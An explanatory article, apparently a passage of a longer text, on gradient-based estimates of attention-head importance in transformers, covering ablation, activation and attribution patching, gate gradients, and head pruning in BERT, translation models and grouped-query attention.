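# Estimating the importance of attention heads from gradients

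## Attention heads, ablation and the first-order shortcut

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. They carry information from one part of a text to another. A large model can have thousands of heads, and some matter much more than others to a given output. The direct way to find out how much a head matters is to remove it, run the model again and measure what changes. A first-order head score estimates the effect of that removal from derivatives. One backward computation gives the derivatives for all heads at once, so this takes less computation than removing each head in turn. Researchers use these scores to make models smaller and to find the heads behind a particular behaviour.

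### What a head computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Between input and output, the model keeps one vector per token position. The vector begins as a learned representation of the token, and every layer adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several heads working in parallel, and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model still commonly used as a test bed, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all.

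Write $x_j$ for the residual-stream vector at position $j$, after a rescaling step at the entrance to the layer. At position $i$ a head does the following:

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by a learned matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
2. It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of the key's length, and applies softmax across positions. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are positive and sum to one.
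3. It averages the values using those weights: $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It multiplies by an output matrix, $z_i = W_O r_i$, and adds $z_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices control what information it passes on. At the end of "The Colosseum is in", for instance, a head might put most of its weight on "Colosseum" and copy what earlier layers have stored there about the building to the final position.

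Textbooks usually describe joining the $r_i$ of all heads end to end and multiplying by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this equals multiplying each $r_i$ by its own block of the matrix and summing the results. Removing a head therefore means deleting one term from a sum, which is well defined but easy to get wrong in code. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found an existing program that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output, after the output matrix had already mixed the heads together. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects measured this way had a correlation of 0.057 with those from zeroing the head before the mixing. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

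### Measuring the true effect

An effect is measured as a change in some number. In pruning, that number is usually the loss, which training minimises. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Interpretability researchers more often choose an output metric suited to one question, such as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a particular wrong one. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) trust this logit difference most because it varies continuously and is close to linear in the residual stream.

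Accuracy is a poor metric for scoring single heads. In Huang's tests, GPT-2 small got 0% of simple additions and 99.5% of copying examples right. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0%, and when accuracy is near 100%, removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing any answers. Below, $M$ stands for whichever continuous metric the researcher has chosen.

A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to output. Ablation is a forward pass in which the researcher overwrites one head's output with something uninformative, zero in the simplest case, and lets the model recompute everything that comes after. Let $z$ be the head's actual output, with all positions stacked into one long vector, and $z'$ the replacement value. The true effect is then

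$$\Delta = M(z') - M(z).$$

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran this experiment on an English-to-French translation model. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, set to 1 in the normal model and 0 for the head under test. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the part of the model that encodes the English sentence, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed individually. For 4 of those 8, removing the head improved the translations.

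Activation patching is the same measurement with a more informative replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of finding which components handle the landmark in "The Colosseum is in". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and stores the head's output. The researcher then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the head's output with the stored one, and records how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Zeroing the head would also remove any information it contributes about the text being English or the sentence stating a fact. The patch mostly preserves that information because both prompts share those features.

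A head's effect therefore depends on the prompt, the metric and the replacement value, so there is no single true effect. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists four common sources for the replacement value: zero, an average over prompts, the head's output on one other prompt, and its output on a noisy copy of the input.

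"True effect" also has a narrow meaning here, namely the change in the output when a head is removed. Some models contain backup heads, which do little for a task until another head fails and then supply part of what is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which this compensation made up about 70% of the lost contribution. Ablation would then show only the other 30%, which is still the true effect and is what a first-order score tries to predict.

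### The first-order estimate

The gradient of $M$ with respect to $z$ is the list of partial derivatives of $M$. Each entry gives the rate at which $M$ changes as one number in $z$ changes and the others stay fixed. A backward pass computes gradients by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training uses this procedure to get derivatives for the weights. The backward pass also produces the derivative of $M$ with respect to every intermediate value, including the outputs of all the heads.

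With $\delta = z' - z$ for the change that the ablation makes, a Taylor expansion around the head's actual output gives

$$M(z+\delta) = M(z) + \nabla M(z)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ at $z$, and $\Phi$ collects everything of third order and above. The first-order estimate keeps only the gradient term:

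$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(z)\cdot\delta.$$

For zero ablation, $\delta = -z$, so the estimate is minus the derivative of $M$ with respect to the head's gate, evaluated at 1. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error $\Delta - \hat\Delta$ as the sum of the two discarded terms, a quadratic term and a remainder. If $M$ is smooth enough along the line from $z$ to $z'$, halving $\delta$ divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight, so the estimate is safest for small changes.

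To illustrate the terms in one variable, suppose a head's output is a single number $z$ and the metric is the S-shaped function $M(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which is what softmax reduces to with two options. Removing the head sets $z$ to 0, where $M$ is 0.5.

When a head's actual output is 1, the metric is 0.731 and the slope of the curve is 0.197. Following the tangent line back by one unit predicts a drop of 0.197, which is 85% of the true drop of 0.231. The quadratic term adds 0.045 to the predicted drop, making it 0.011 too large, and the remainder corrects this excess.

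For a head whose output is 4, the metric is 0.982 and the curve is almost level, with a slope of 0.018. The tangent predicts that ablating the head will lower the metric by 0.071. The true drop is 0.482, nearly seven times as much, and adding the quadratic term only raises the prediction to 0.207. Both estimates are too small because they use the curve's shape at 4, and the curve is much steeper at lower outputs.

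In an early use of the approximation, *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) applied it to image networks. They wrote out the remainder but dropped it, mainly because of the computation it required. They added that the ReLU function in such networks, which is made of two straight pieces, tends to keep the second-order term small. This second reason is weaker for attention heads, because every attention layer contains a softmax, which is curved.

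The argument for transformers is different. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the first-order version of activation patching to interpretability, Nanda reasons that a single head contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so swapping its output changes the model as a whole only slightly. In Nanda's experience, the approximation is decent for head outputs but bad for the entire residual stream at a position.

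### What the shortcut saves

Exact ablation takes one forward pass per head per prompt. The first-order estimate for zero ablation takes one forward and one backward pass per prompt, however many heads the model has. The estimate for patching needs a second forward pass to collect the replacement values. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so the patching estimate takes roughly as much computation as four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as much computation as the estimate.

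For small models, the shortcut may not save enough computation to matter. Huang's complete experiment on GPT-2 small, including exact ablation of all 144 heads, ran in under 200 seconds on one desktop-class processor with no graphics card. The shortcut is useful when the model is large, when the effect has to be averaged over many prompts, or when the scores need recomputing after every removal.

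### Pruning a model and locating a behaviour

Pruning removes parts of a trained model to make it smaller or faster. Molchanov and colleagues define the task as choosing which components to keep, up to a fixed number, so that the loss stays as close as possible to its original value. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ subsets, or about $2\times10^{43}$ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In practice people score the components, remove the lowest-scoring ones and often score the rest again.

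Michel and colleagues pruned heads this way with a gradient score. They could remove about 20% of the heads in their translation model, and 40% of those in BERT, a 2018 Google language model, before performance noticeably suffered. Removing half of BERT's heads made it up to 17.5% faster. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) still uses first-order scores, pruning one layer at a time and recomputing the gradients after each. Other recent methods measure the effect of removing heads directly instead of estimating it. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and Assefa (2026) mask heads on a small set of reasoning problems and use the measured damage to decide which weights to cut. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) works with models in which several query heads share one set of keys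 and values, and tests and removes each group as a unit.

The other use is to find the heads responsible for a behaviour, such as those that lead a model to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses first-order scores to find heads that drive a model's internal features for spatial relations such as "on top of". Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, recommend using the scores as a filter and then patching the highest-ranking components exactly. Exact patching shows which of these components scored too high, but a head with a large true effect and a small score may never be patched, so false negatives are the more serious error here.

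Importance scores can be wrong for individual heads and still be good enough for pruning, as long as they identify a set of heads that is safe to remove together. Locating a behaviour requires the right effect for each head, including its sign, because some heads make the correct answer less likely.

Even correct effects for individual heads do not show which heads can safely be removed together. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, removing one has almost no effect, but removing both breaks the model. Huang also notes that safely removing a head does not prove it had no function, because it may have been doing something specific that the rest of the model could do without.

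Michel and colleagues found that pruning heads in the order of their gradient scores worked better than pruning them in the order of the exact drop in performance from removing each head alone. The two orders differ in more than precision, because the gradient score averages the absolute sensitivity of the loss over examples, while the exact measurement was a change in translation quality or accuracy. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that a better estimate of single-head effects will automatically make a better pruning score.

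The two uses also depend on opposite ends of the ranking. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared first-order scores with exact single-head patching on Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-70B. The sizes of the effects had a correlation of 0.983, and the two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60. Either method would therefore have identified nearly the same set of most influential heads. Pruning removes heads from the low end of the ranking, and agreement at the top is little evidence that the scores are reliable there. Many of those heads may have effects so close to zero that their order hardly matters, but an influential head ranked among them by mistake would be one of the first removed.

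## Computing a head's gate gradient

Michel and colleagues computed their pruning score from the gate gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to $g_h$, the gate on the output of head $h$. The gate stays at 1 throughout the calculation.

### The procedure

For a set of $N$ example texts, the calculation has five steps:

1. Give every head a gate with the value 1. The same gate scales the head's output at all token positions.
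2. Run a text $x$ forward through the model, compute its loss $L(x)$, and run backward to get $\partial L(x)/\partial g_h$ for every head.
3. Take the absolute value of each derivative.
4. Do the same for the other texts and average the results: $I_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left|\partial L(x_n)/\partial g_h\right|$.
5. Divide each score by the root of the summed squares of the scores in its layer: $\hat I_h = I_h \big/ \sqrt{\sum_{k} I_k^2}$, where $k$ runs over the heads of that layer.

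Pruning then removes the heads with the smallest $\hat I_h$.

Zero-ablating head $h$ changes the loss on a text $x$ by $-\partial L(x)/\partial g_h$, to first order. The score $I_h$ uses the absolute value of this derivative, so it estimates the size of the change on a typical text but not its sign.

The absolute value has to be taken before averaging over texts. Michel and colleagues found this crucial, because otherwise large positive and large negative derivatives from different texts cancel. This is easy to miss in code because training software normally returns one derivative per gate for a whole batch, already summed over its texts. Giving each text its own copy of the gates keeps the derivatives separate and still takes only one backward pass per batch.

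Each score estimates a head's importance when all the other heads are present. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues for recomputing the scores after each removal, because the gradients of the remaining heads change.

### Equivalent forms

With the gate in place, the head adds $g_h z_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. By the chain rule,

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h}\right|_{g_h=1} = \sum_i z_i \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

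The gate gradient is therefore the dot product of the head's output with the gradient at that output, summed over positions. A program can store these two quantities and compute the gate gradient without adding gates to the model. Because $z_i = W_O r_i$, the dot product of $r_i$ with its gradient gives the same number. This is convenient because most implementations keep the heads separate only until they apply the output matrix.

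The gate gradient also has an expression in terms of attention weights. The head's output is $z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O v_j$, which is linear in the weights $A_{ij}$. If each weight counts as a free number, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} = (W_O v_j)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}.$$

Multiplying by $A_{ij}$ and summing over $j$ turns the right-hand side back into $z_i \cdot \partial L/\partial z_i$, so

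$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h}\right|_{g_h=1} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}}.$$

Scaling all of a head's attention weights by the same factor has the same effect on its output as scaling its gate by that factor. With the gate at 1, its gradient is therefore $\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$, where the derivatives do not pass through the softmax that produced the weights. Some head scores start from $\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$ instead of a gate. They match the magnitude of the gate gradient only if they add the positive and negative products $A_{ij}\,\partial L/\partial A_{ij}$ before taking an absolute value.

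### A two-token example

Suppose a model reads "The cat" and has only two possible next words, "sat" and "ran". Its residual stream holds two numbers, which serve directly as the logits of those words. A head in the last layer, working at the position of "cat", puts a weight of 0.75 on "The" and 0.25 on "cat". After the output matrix, the value vector from "The" is $(2, 0)$ and the one from "cat" is $(0, 4)$. The head's output is

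$$z = 0.75\,(2,0) + 0.25\,(0,4) = (1.5,\ 1).$$

The rest of the model contributes $(0.5, 1)$. The logits are then $(2, 2)$ and each word gets a probability of 0.5.

If the text continues with "sat", the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the word's probability, minus 1 for the correct word, which gives $(-0.5, 0.5)$. The gate gradient is therefore $1.5\times(-0.5) + 1\times0.5 = -0.25$. The derivatives with respect to the attention weights are $-1$ for "The" and $2$ for "cat". Multiplying each weight by its derivative and adding gives the same result, $0.75\times(-1) + 0.25\times 2 = -0.25$.

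The estimated increase in loss from removing the head is therefore 0.25. Actually removing it leaves logits of $(0.5, 1)$ and lowers the probability of "sat" to 0.378, which raises the loss by 0.281. If the text continues with "ran" instead, the gradient changes sign.

| Next word | Gate gradient | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sat" | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.281 |
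| "ran" | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.219 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.031 |
| Average of absolute values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two rows give very different impressions of the same head's importance. If both continuations are equally common, removing the head shifts the loss on each text by about a quarter but raises the average loss by only 0.031. The score $I_h$ estimates the average absolute change per text, so anyone checking it against exact ablations needs to compare it with that quantity. Even a perfect $I_h$ can differ greatly from the change in average loss.

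### Why the mean gradient vanishes and the mean absolute gradient does not

The average in the table is zero because no small change to the gate can lower the average loss. The model already assigns each word a probability equal to its true frequency.

When a model is at a minimum of its training loss, every head's mean gate gradient on the training data is zero, however much the model depends on the head. Multiplying all entries of a head's output matrix by a constant has the same effect as setting its gate to that constant, so the mean gate gradient equals the sum, over all entries of the matrix, of the entry times its mean gradient. At a minimum, all these mean weight gradients are zero. Real models stop somewhat short of a minimum, and researchers often score heads on data from a different task, so in practice the mean gate gradient is small but not zero.

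The gradient can still be large on single texts. Molchanov and colleagues made this argument in 2016 for image networks. If the per-example values are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. After training, the score therefore measures how much the gate gradient varies between examples.

### From *Skeletonization* to the Taylor criteria

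The gate gradient is about three decades older than its use on attention heads. In *Skeletonization*, from the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a pass through the training set for every unit. They estimated it by multiplying each unit's activity by a coefficient and taking minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. They kept the sign and, because the derivative fluctuated, averaged it over time, with a weight of 0.8 on the old estimate and 0.2 on the new value.

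In one of their tests, a network had four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, so it needed only the first. Its connection strengths fell with the correlations, from 3.15 to about zero. The gate derivative was 0.46 for the first input and at most 0.03 in magnitude for the others. This estimate was far below the first input's measured relevance of 5.36, but it correctly identified the input the network needed.

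In another test, the choice of loss changed which hidden unit scored higher. One unit handled a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the single exception. With the absolute error, the scores averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The slope of the squared error shrinks as an output approaches its target, and the network had learned the rule cases better than the exception. Language models have a similar problem, because the derivative of their usual loss with respect to the correct word's logit approaches zero as that word's probability approaches 1.

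*Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1990) took the opposite approach and dropped the first-order term, assuming that training had reached a minimum, where the mean gradient is zero. It scored individual weights instead of units. It also assumed that the effects of deleting several weights add up and that terms beyond the second order are negligible. The score for a weight $u_k$ is then $\tfrac12 h_{kk}u_k^2$, where $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. In a digit-recognition network with 2,578 free parameters, the predicted rise in the loss matched the actual rise for about the first 800 deletions.

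The disagreement is partly about what to estimate. For the gate in the two-token example, the *Optimal Brain Damage* formula gives 0.031, which is almost exactly the true rise in average loss. The mean absolute gradient gives 0.25, which is the average absolute change per text. Mozer and Smolensky could use a signed average because they trained on the squared error but scored with the absolute error, whose derivatives need not average to zero at a minimum of the squared error.

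In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues brought back the first-order term in their Taylor criterion. For each image, the criterion multiplies a feature map (the output of one filter in an image network) by its gradient, averages over the positions in the map, and takes the absolute value. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from actually removing each of the 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16, an image network they had fine-tuned to recognise bird species. Within layers, the rank correlation averaged 0.73 for the Taylor criterion (ranging from 0.54 to 0.95) and 0.59 for *Optimal Brain Damage*. But the two methods tied at 0.58 within the layers of AlexNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection.

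The same experiments support ignoring the sign of a map's effect on the loss when pruning. Starting with the maps that had the smallest absolute effect preserved accuracy better than starting with those whose removal lowered the loss the most, even though both orders came from exact measurements.

Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, returned to explicit gates and squared the gradient instead of taking its absolute value, which connects the score to Fisher information. They also found that the gate's position matters. In ResNet-18, an image network, they placed gates before or after batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map using its own statistics. For the first convolution in each block, the rank correlation with exact removal was 0.955 with the gate after this step and 0.275 with the gate before it, probably because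 the rescaling partly undoes the effect of an earlier gate. A gate on an attention head avoids this problem as long as nothing later rescales that head's output separately.

### What normalising within layers changes

Dividing every score in a layer by the same constant preserves the order of heads within that layer, but it can change how they rank against heads in other layers. Suppose two heads in one layer score 0.8 and 0.6, and two heads in another layer score 0.08 and 0.06. Pruning two heads by raw score removes both heads from the second layer. After step 5 of the procedure, both layers have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, so pruning two heads removes the lower-scoring head from each layer. If the raw scores were accurate, this removes a head with an effect of 0.6 and keeps one with an effect of 0.08.

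Normalisation also protects the top head of every layer from a near-zero score. The squared scores in a layer sum to 1, so in a layer of 12 heads the highest score is at least $1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.29, even if the layer as a whole barely affects the output.

The evidence for normalising comes from the 2016 experiments. In the bird-recognition network, the Taylor criterion's rank correlation with exact removal across all layers was only 0.14 with raw scores. Dividing each layer's scores by the root of their summed squares raised it to 0.73, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 raised it to 0.67. Part of this gain probably arises because the 2016 formula averages over the positions in a feature map, and the maps in VGG-16 get smaller with depth, which puts raw scores from different layers on different scales. Attention heads do not have this problem, since every head in a model like BERT covers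 the same token positions.

By 2019, Molchanov and colleagues no longer supported the rule, objecting that it treats all layers as equally important and fails in networks with skip connections, which carry information around a layer. On ResNet-101, a deep image network of this kind, the 2016 criterion had a rank correlation of 0.29 with exact removal over all layers. Squared gate gradients, with no layer normalisation, reached 0.965. A transformer's residual stream is also a skip connection around every layer, so the objection plausibly applies to attention heads.

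Gate gradients are in units of loss, so raw scores from different layers are comparable. Normalising the scores within each layer loses those units and spreads the removed heads across layers. This can still be worthwhile if pruning by raw scores would remove every head in a layer, because errors in the first-order estimate are likely to add up there. It makes little sense when the aim is to find the most influential heads in the model.

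### The tests on translation and BERT

Michel and colleagues applied the normalised score to two models. The first, an English-to-French translation model, had six layers of 16 heads for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence, within the translation, and from the translation to the source. The second, a version of BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, had 144 heads.

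The translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale up to 100. Removing any one of its 96 source-sentence heads changed this score by at most 0.53 points. Removing all but the best head in a single layer was often harmless too, and in BERT it made no statistically significant difference in any layer. The clear exception was the translation model's last layer of attention from translation to source, where keeping only one head lowered BLEU by 13.56 points.

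These effects carried over to some extent when Michel and colleagues repeated the single-head ablations on text from a different domain. For both models, the new effects correlated with the original ones at above 0.5.

To prune a model, they ranked all its heads by gate gradient and removed 10% at a time, without retraining. Performance fell sharply after they removed more than 20% of the heads from the translation model or 40% from BERT, and neither model performed well with only one head in every layer. The fraction of heads that could be removed safely also varied by task. It was 50% for two BERT models fine-tuned for other tasks and 60% for a third.

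The effect of removing heads also depended on the type of attention. The translation model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either kind of within-sentence attention, but removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the translation to the source made its translations drastically worse.

Pruning heads in gradient order worked better than pruning them in the order given by exact single-head ablations. This is surprising because, for the translation model, Michel and colleagues measured the ablation effects on the same test set they then used to judge the pruned models, but computed the gradients on test sets from earlier years. However, a single-head ablation measures the effect of removing a head with all the others in place, which is no longer the case once pruning begins.

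After one or two passes through the training data, removing heads from a smaller translation model lowered its performance in proportion to the number removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass on, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its original score. The gate gradient can therefore separate important heads from unimportant ones only after the model has trained long enough for its heads to differ in importance.

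### The score on more recent models

In *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the score to remove the most important heads instead. They trained BERT on five tasks at once, scored the heads separately for each task, and cut the top 30% for one task at a time. Accuracy on judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 83.9% to 58.2%, compared with 80.7% after removing the same number of random heads. Accuracy on sorting news by topic fell from 94.5% to 80.0% when they cut that task's own top heads, but stayed above 86% when they cut the top heads of any other task. The top-ranked heads therefore include ones that matter, some of them mainly to one task.

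In *Entropy Meets Importance*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2025) scored heads with 32 examples and pruned the lowest-scoring ones from BERT models fine-tuned for eight language tasks. They also tested a score that combines the gate gradient with attention entropy, a measure of how evenly a head spreads its attention. The table gives average performance over the eight tasks, which was 86.8 before pruning.

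| Order of removal | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 |
| Gate gradient | 86.4 | 84.5 | 79.5 |
| Gate gradient and entropy | 86.5 | 85.2 | 81.4 |

Pruning by gate gradient works far better than chance once it goes beyond the first few heads, but it still causes sudden drops in score on some tasks. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, the score fell from 73.2 with 30% of heads removed to 59.5 with 50% removed. Choi and colleagues attribute such drops to the loss of heads that concentrate on a few decisive words. In their account, the gate gradient can miss these heads because it can be the same for two heads with very different attention patterns. They also observed that pruning by gate gradient alone removed heads mainly from the lower layers.

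Adding entropy helped most when many heads were removed, and it also helped on the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. However, the balance between entropy and the gate gradient was tuned for every task and pruning level. Some of the gain may come from this tuning, which isn't possible with the gate gradient alone.

For large models, the time and memory needed to compute gradients become a concern. In *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) pruned heads and feed-forward units in LLaMA-7B using squared products of weights and their gradients. With full gradients, this took 1,949 seconds and 11.6 gigabytes of memory. Replacing the full gradients with those of small added matrices, a technique borrowed from LoRA fine-tuning, reduced this to 984 seconds and 5.5 gigabytes. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tests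 was nearly the same, at 56.3% with full gradients and 56.6% with the substitute.

Such methods use much of their memory to store a gradient for every weight. Gate gradients do not require this, because a program can freeze all the weights and request only one derivative per head, or 1,024 per text for LLaMA-7B. The backward pass still has to keep the model's intermediate values in memory.

### Heads that share keys and values

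Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. This saves memory during text generation, when the model must store the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *QK-Wanda* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1-8B, where each layer has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so every four query heads share one key head and one value head.

Each query head still computes its own attention weights and has its own block of the output matrix, so a gate on its output works as before and the identities above still hold. But removing one query head does not free the keys and values, because the other three heads in its group still use them. *Magnitude Profile Pruning* (2026), which scores heads from their weights alone, removes query heads individually and deletes the shared keys and values only when all the query heads in the group have been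 removed. If a quarter of the query heads were removed at random, only one group in 256 would lose all four, which is about one group in the whole of Llama 3.1-8B.

The alternative is one gate for the whole group, matching the unit that *Prune, Update and Trim* removes. By the chain rule, the derivative for a group gate is the sum of the derivatives for its query heads:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_{\text{group}}} = \sum_{h\in\text{group}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial g_h}.$$

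The absolute value comes after this sum. If the four derivatives on a text are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, the group's score on that text is 0.1, while adding the absolute values would give 0.7. Other pruning methods for these models can add scores within a group because their scores are never negative. *OBCache* (2025), for example, sums squared errors over the query heads to decide which stored keys and values to discard. Adding the head scores $I_h$ in the same way gives only an upper limit on the group's gate-gradient score.

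A gate on the shared value vectors gives the same derivative as a gate on the group's outputs, because each output is linear in the values. A gate on the shared keys gives a different derivative, because setting the keys to zero makes every query-key product zero, and the softmax then spreads attention evenly over all available positions. The four heads would still add an average of the values to the residual stream, so the derivative at that gate estimates the effect of making their attention uniform rather than of removing the heads.

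## Attribution patching for attention heads

The gate gradient estimates the effect of setting a head's output to zero. Attribution patching similarly estimates the effect of replacing that output with the head's output on another prompt. Nanda developed the method at Anthropic in early 2022 as a faster substitute for activation patching.

### The procedure

A common test case is the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a contrasting prompt, for which the right continuation is "John". The calculation has five steps:

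1. Choose a clean prompt and a contrasting prompt that differ in one detail and have the same number of tokens. Choose a metric $M$ that separates the two answers, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store the output $z'_{h,i}$ of every head $h$ at every position $i$.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the outputs $z_{h,i}$ and compute $M$.
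4. Run backward from $M$ on the clean prompt to get the gradient at every head's output.
5. For each head, multiply the gradient by the change in output, entry by entry, and add up the products:

$$\hat\Delta_h = \sum_i \left(z'_{h,i} - z_{h,i}\right)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_{h,i}}.$$

Scoring every head in the model on one prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass. For a set of pairs, the researcher repeats this on each pair and averages the scores.

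The choice of prompts determines which heads can get a nonzero score. A head that has the same output on both prompts scores zero, however much the model depends on it. In the example, every head scores zero at every position before the second clause's name, because heads only take information from earlier tokens, which are the same in both prompts. This scoring is mostly an advantage, because it excludes heads with more general functions and leaves those that track who gave the bag.

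The prompts do not have to match this closely for the method to work. Kramár and colleagues also tried a pair of unrelated text fragments on Pythia language models, and the scores were only somewhat less effective at finding the most important components.

### A three-dimensional example

Suppose a head acts only at the final position and its output has three entries. The output is $z = (2, 1, 0)$ on the clean prompt and $z' = (0, 1, 1)$ on the contrasting one. With the rest of the clean run fixed, let the metric depend on the head's output as

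$$M(z) = 3z_1 - \tfrac12 z_1^2 - z_2 - z_3.$$

The clean value of $M$ is 3, so the model favours "Mary". The gradient is $(3 - z_1, -1, -1)$, which equals $(1, -1, -1)$ at the clean output. The change in output is $(-2, 0, 1)$, so the score is

$$\hat\Delta = (-2)(1) + (0)(-1) + (1)(-1) = -3.$$

An exact patch lowers $M$ to $-2$, so the true effect is $-5$. The estimate is too small because the slope in the first entry rises from 1 to 3 as that entry falls from 2 to 0.

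If we instead replace the head's output with zero, the change is $-z = (-2, -1, 0)$ and the score is $-2 + 1 + 0 = -1$. The gate gradient is $z\cdot\nabla M = 2 - 1 = 1$. For any head, the score with $z' = 0$ is the negative of the gate gradient, so if $M$ is the loss, the pruning score $I_h$ is the average absolute attribution patching score with zero as the replacement value. The second entry of the head's output is the same on both prompts, so it contributes to the score when the replacement is zero but not when the replacement is the output from the other prompt.

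Nanda also applied the zero version to individual attention weights, using the products $A_{ij}\,\partial M/\partial A_{ij}$ that add up to the gate gradient. This requires no contrasting prompt. Ranking heads by their largest product found many of the heads already known to matter for the John and Mary task. It also appeared to find heads with more general roles, such as predicting that the next word should be a name.

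### Output, query, key or value

A score for a head's output covers every change in the head between the two prompts. Scores for its queries, keys and values help to show what kind of change it was. Writing $\Delta A_{ij}$ and $\Delta v_j$ for the differences between the prompts, the change in output is

$$z'_i - z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_O\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_O v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_O\,\Delta v_j.$$

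The head's value score is the dot product of the gradient with the first sum, and the score for patching its attention weights is the dot product with the second. The last sum is a joint effect of the two changes, and only the output score includes it. In the John and Mary task, some late heads copy a name to the final position. Both names are available to these heads on both prompts, so the main change is in which name they attend to.

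Query and key scores show why the attention weights changed, but they are less reliable because a change in a query or key passes through the softmax. Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly for these scores, as explained in the section on saturated attention. They also score each head's output, partly because a head's query score is zero when its query is the same for both prompts.

### Scoring positions or whole heads

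The formula is a sum over positions, so leaving out the sum gives a separate score for each position. These scores show where in the text a head matters. They also prevent positive and negative scores from cancelling, as when a head that scores 2 at one position and −2 at another gets a total of zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore treat each position as a separate component. Nanda found that separating positions made little difference for the John and Mary task, in which each head mostly moves information from one position to one other.

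The scores of all heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention output. A sum of scores from different layers has no such meaning, because the change in a later head's output already includes the effects of changes in earlier heads.

### Which run to patch

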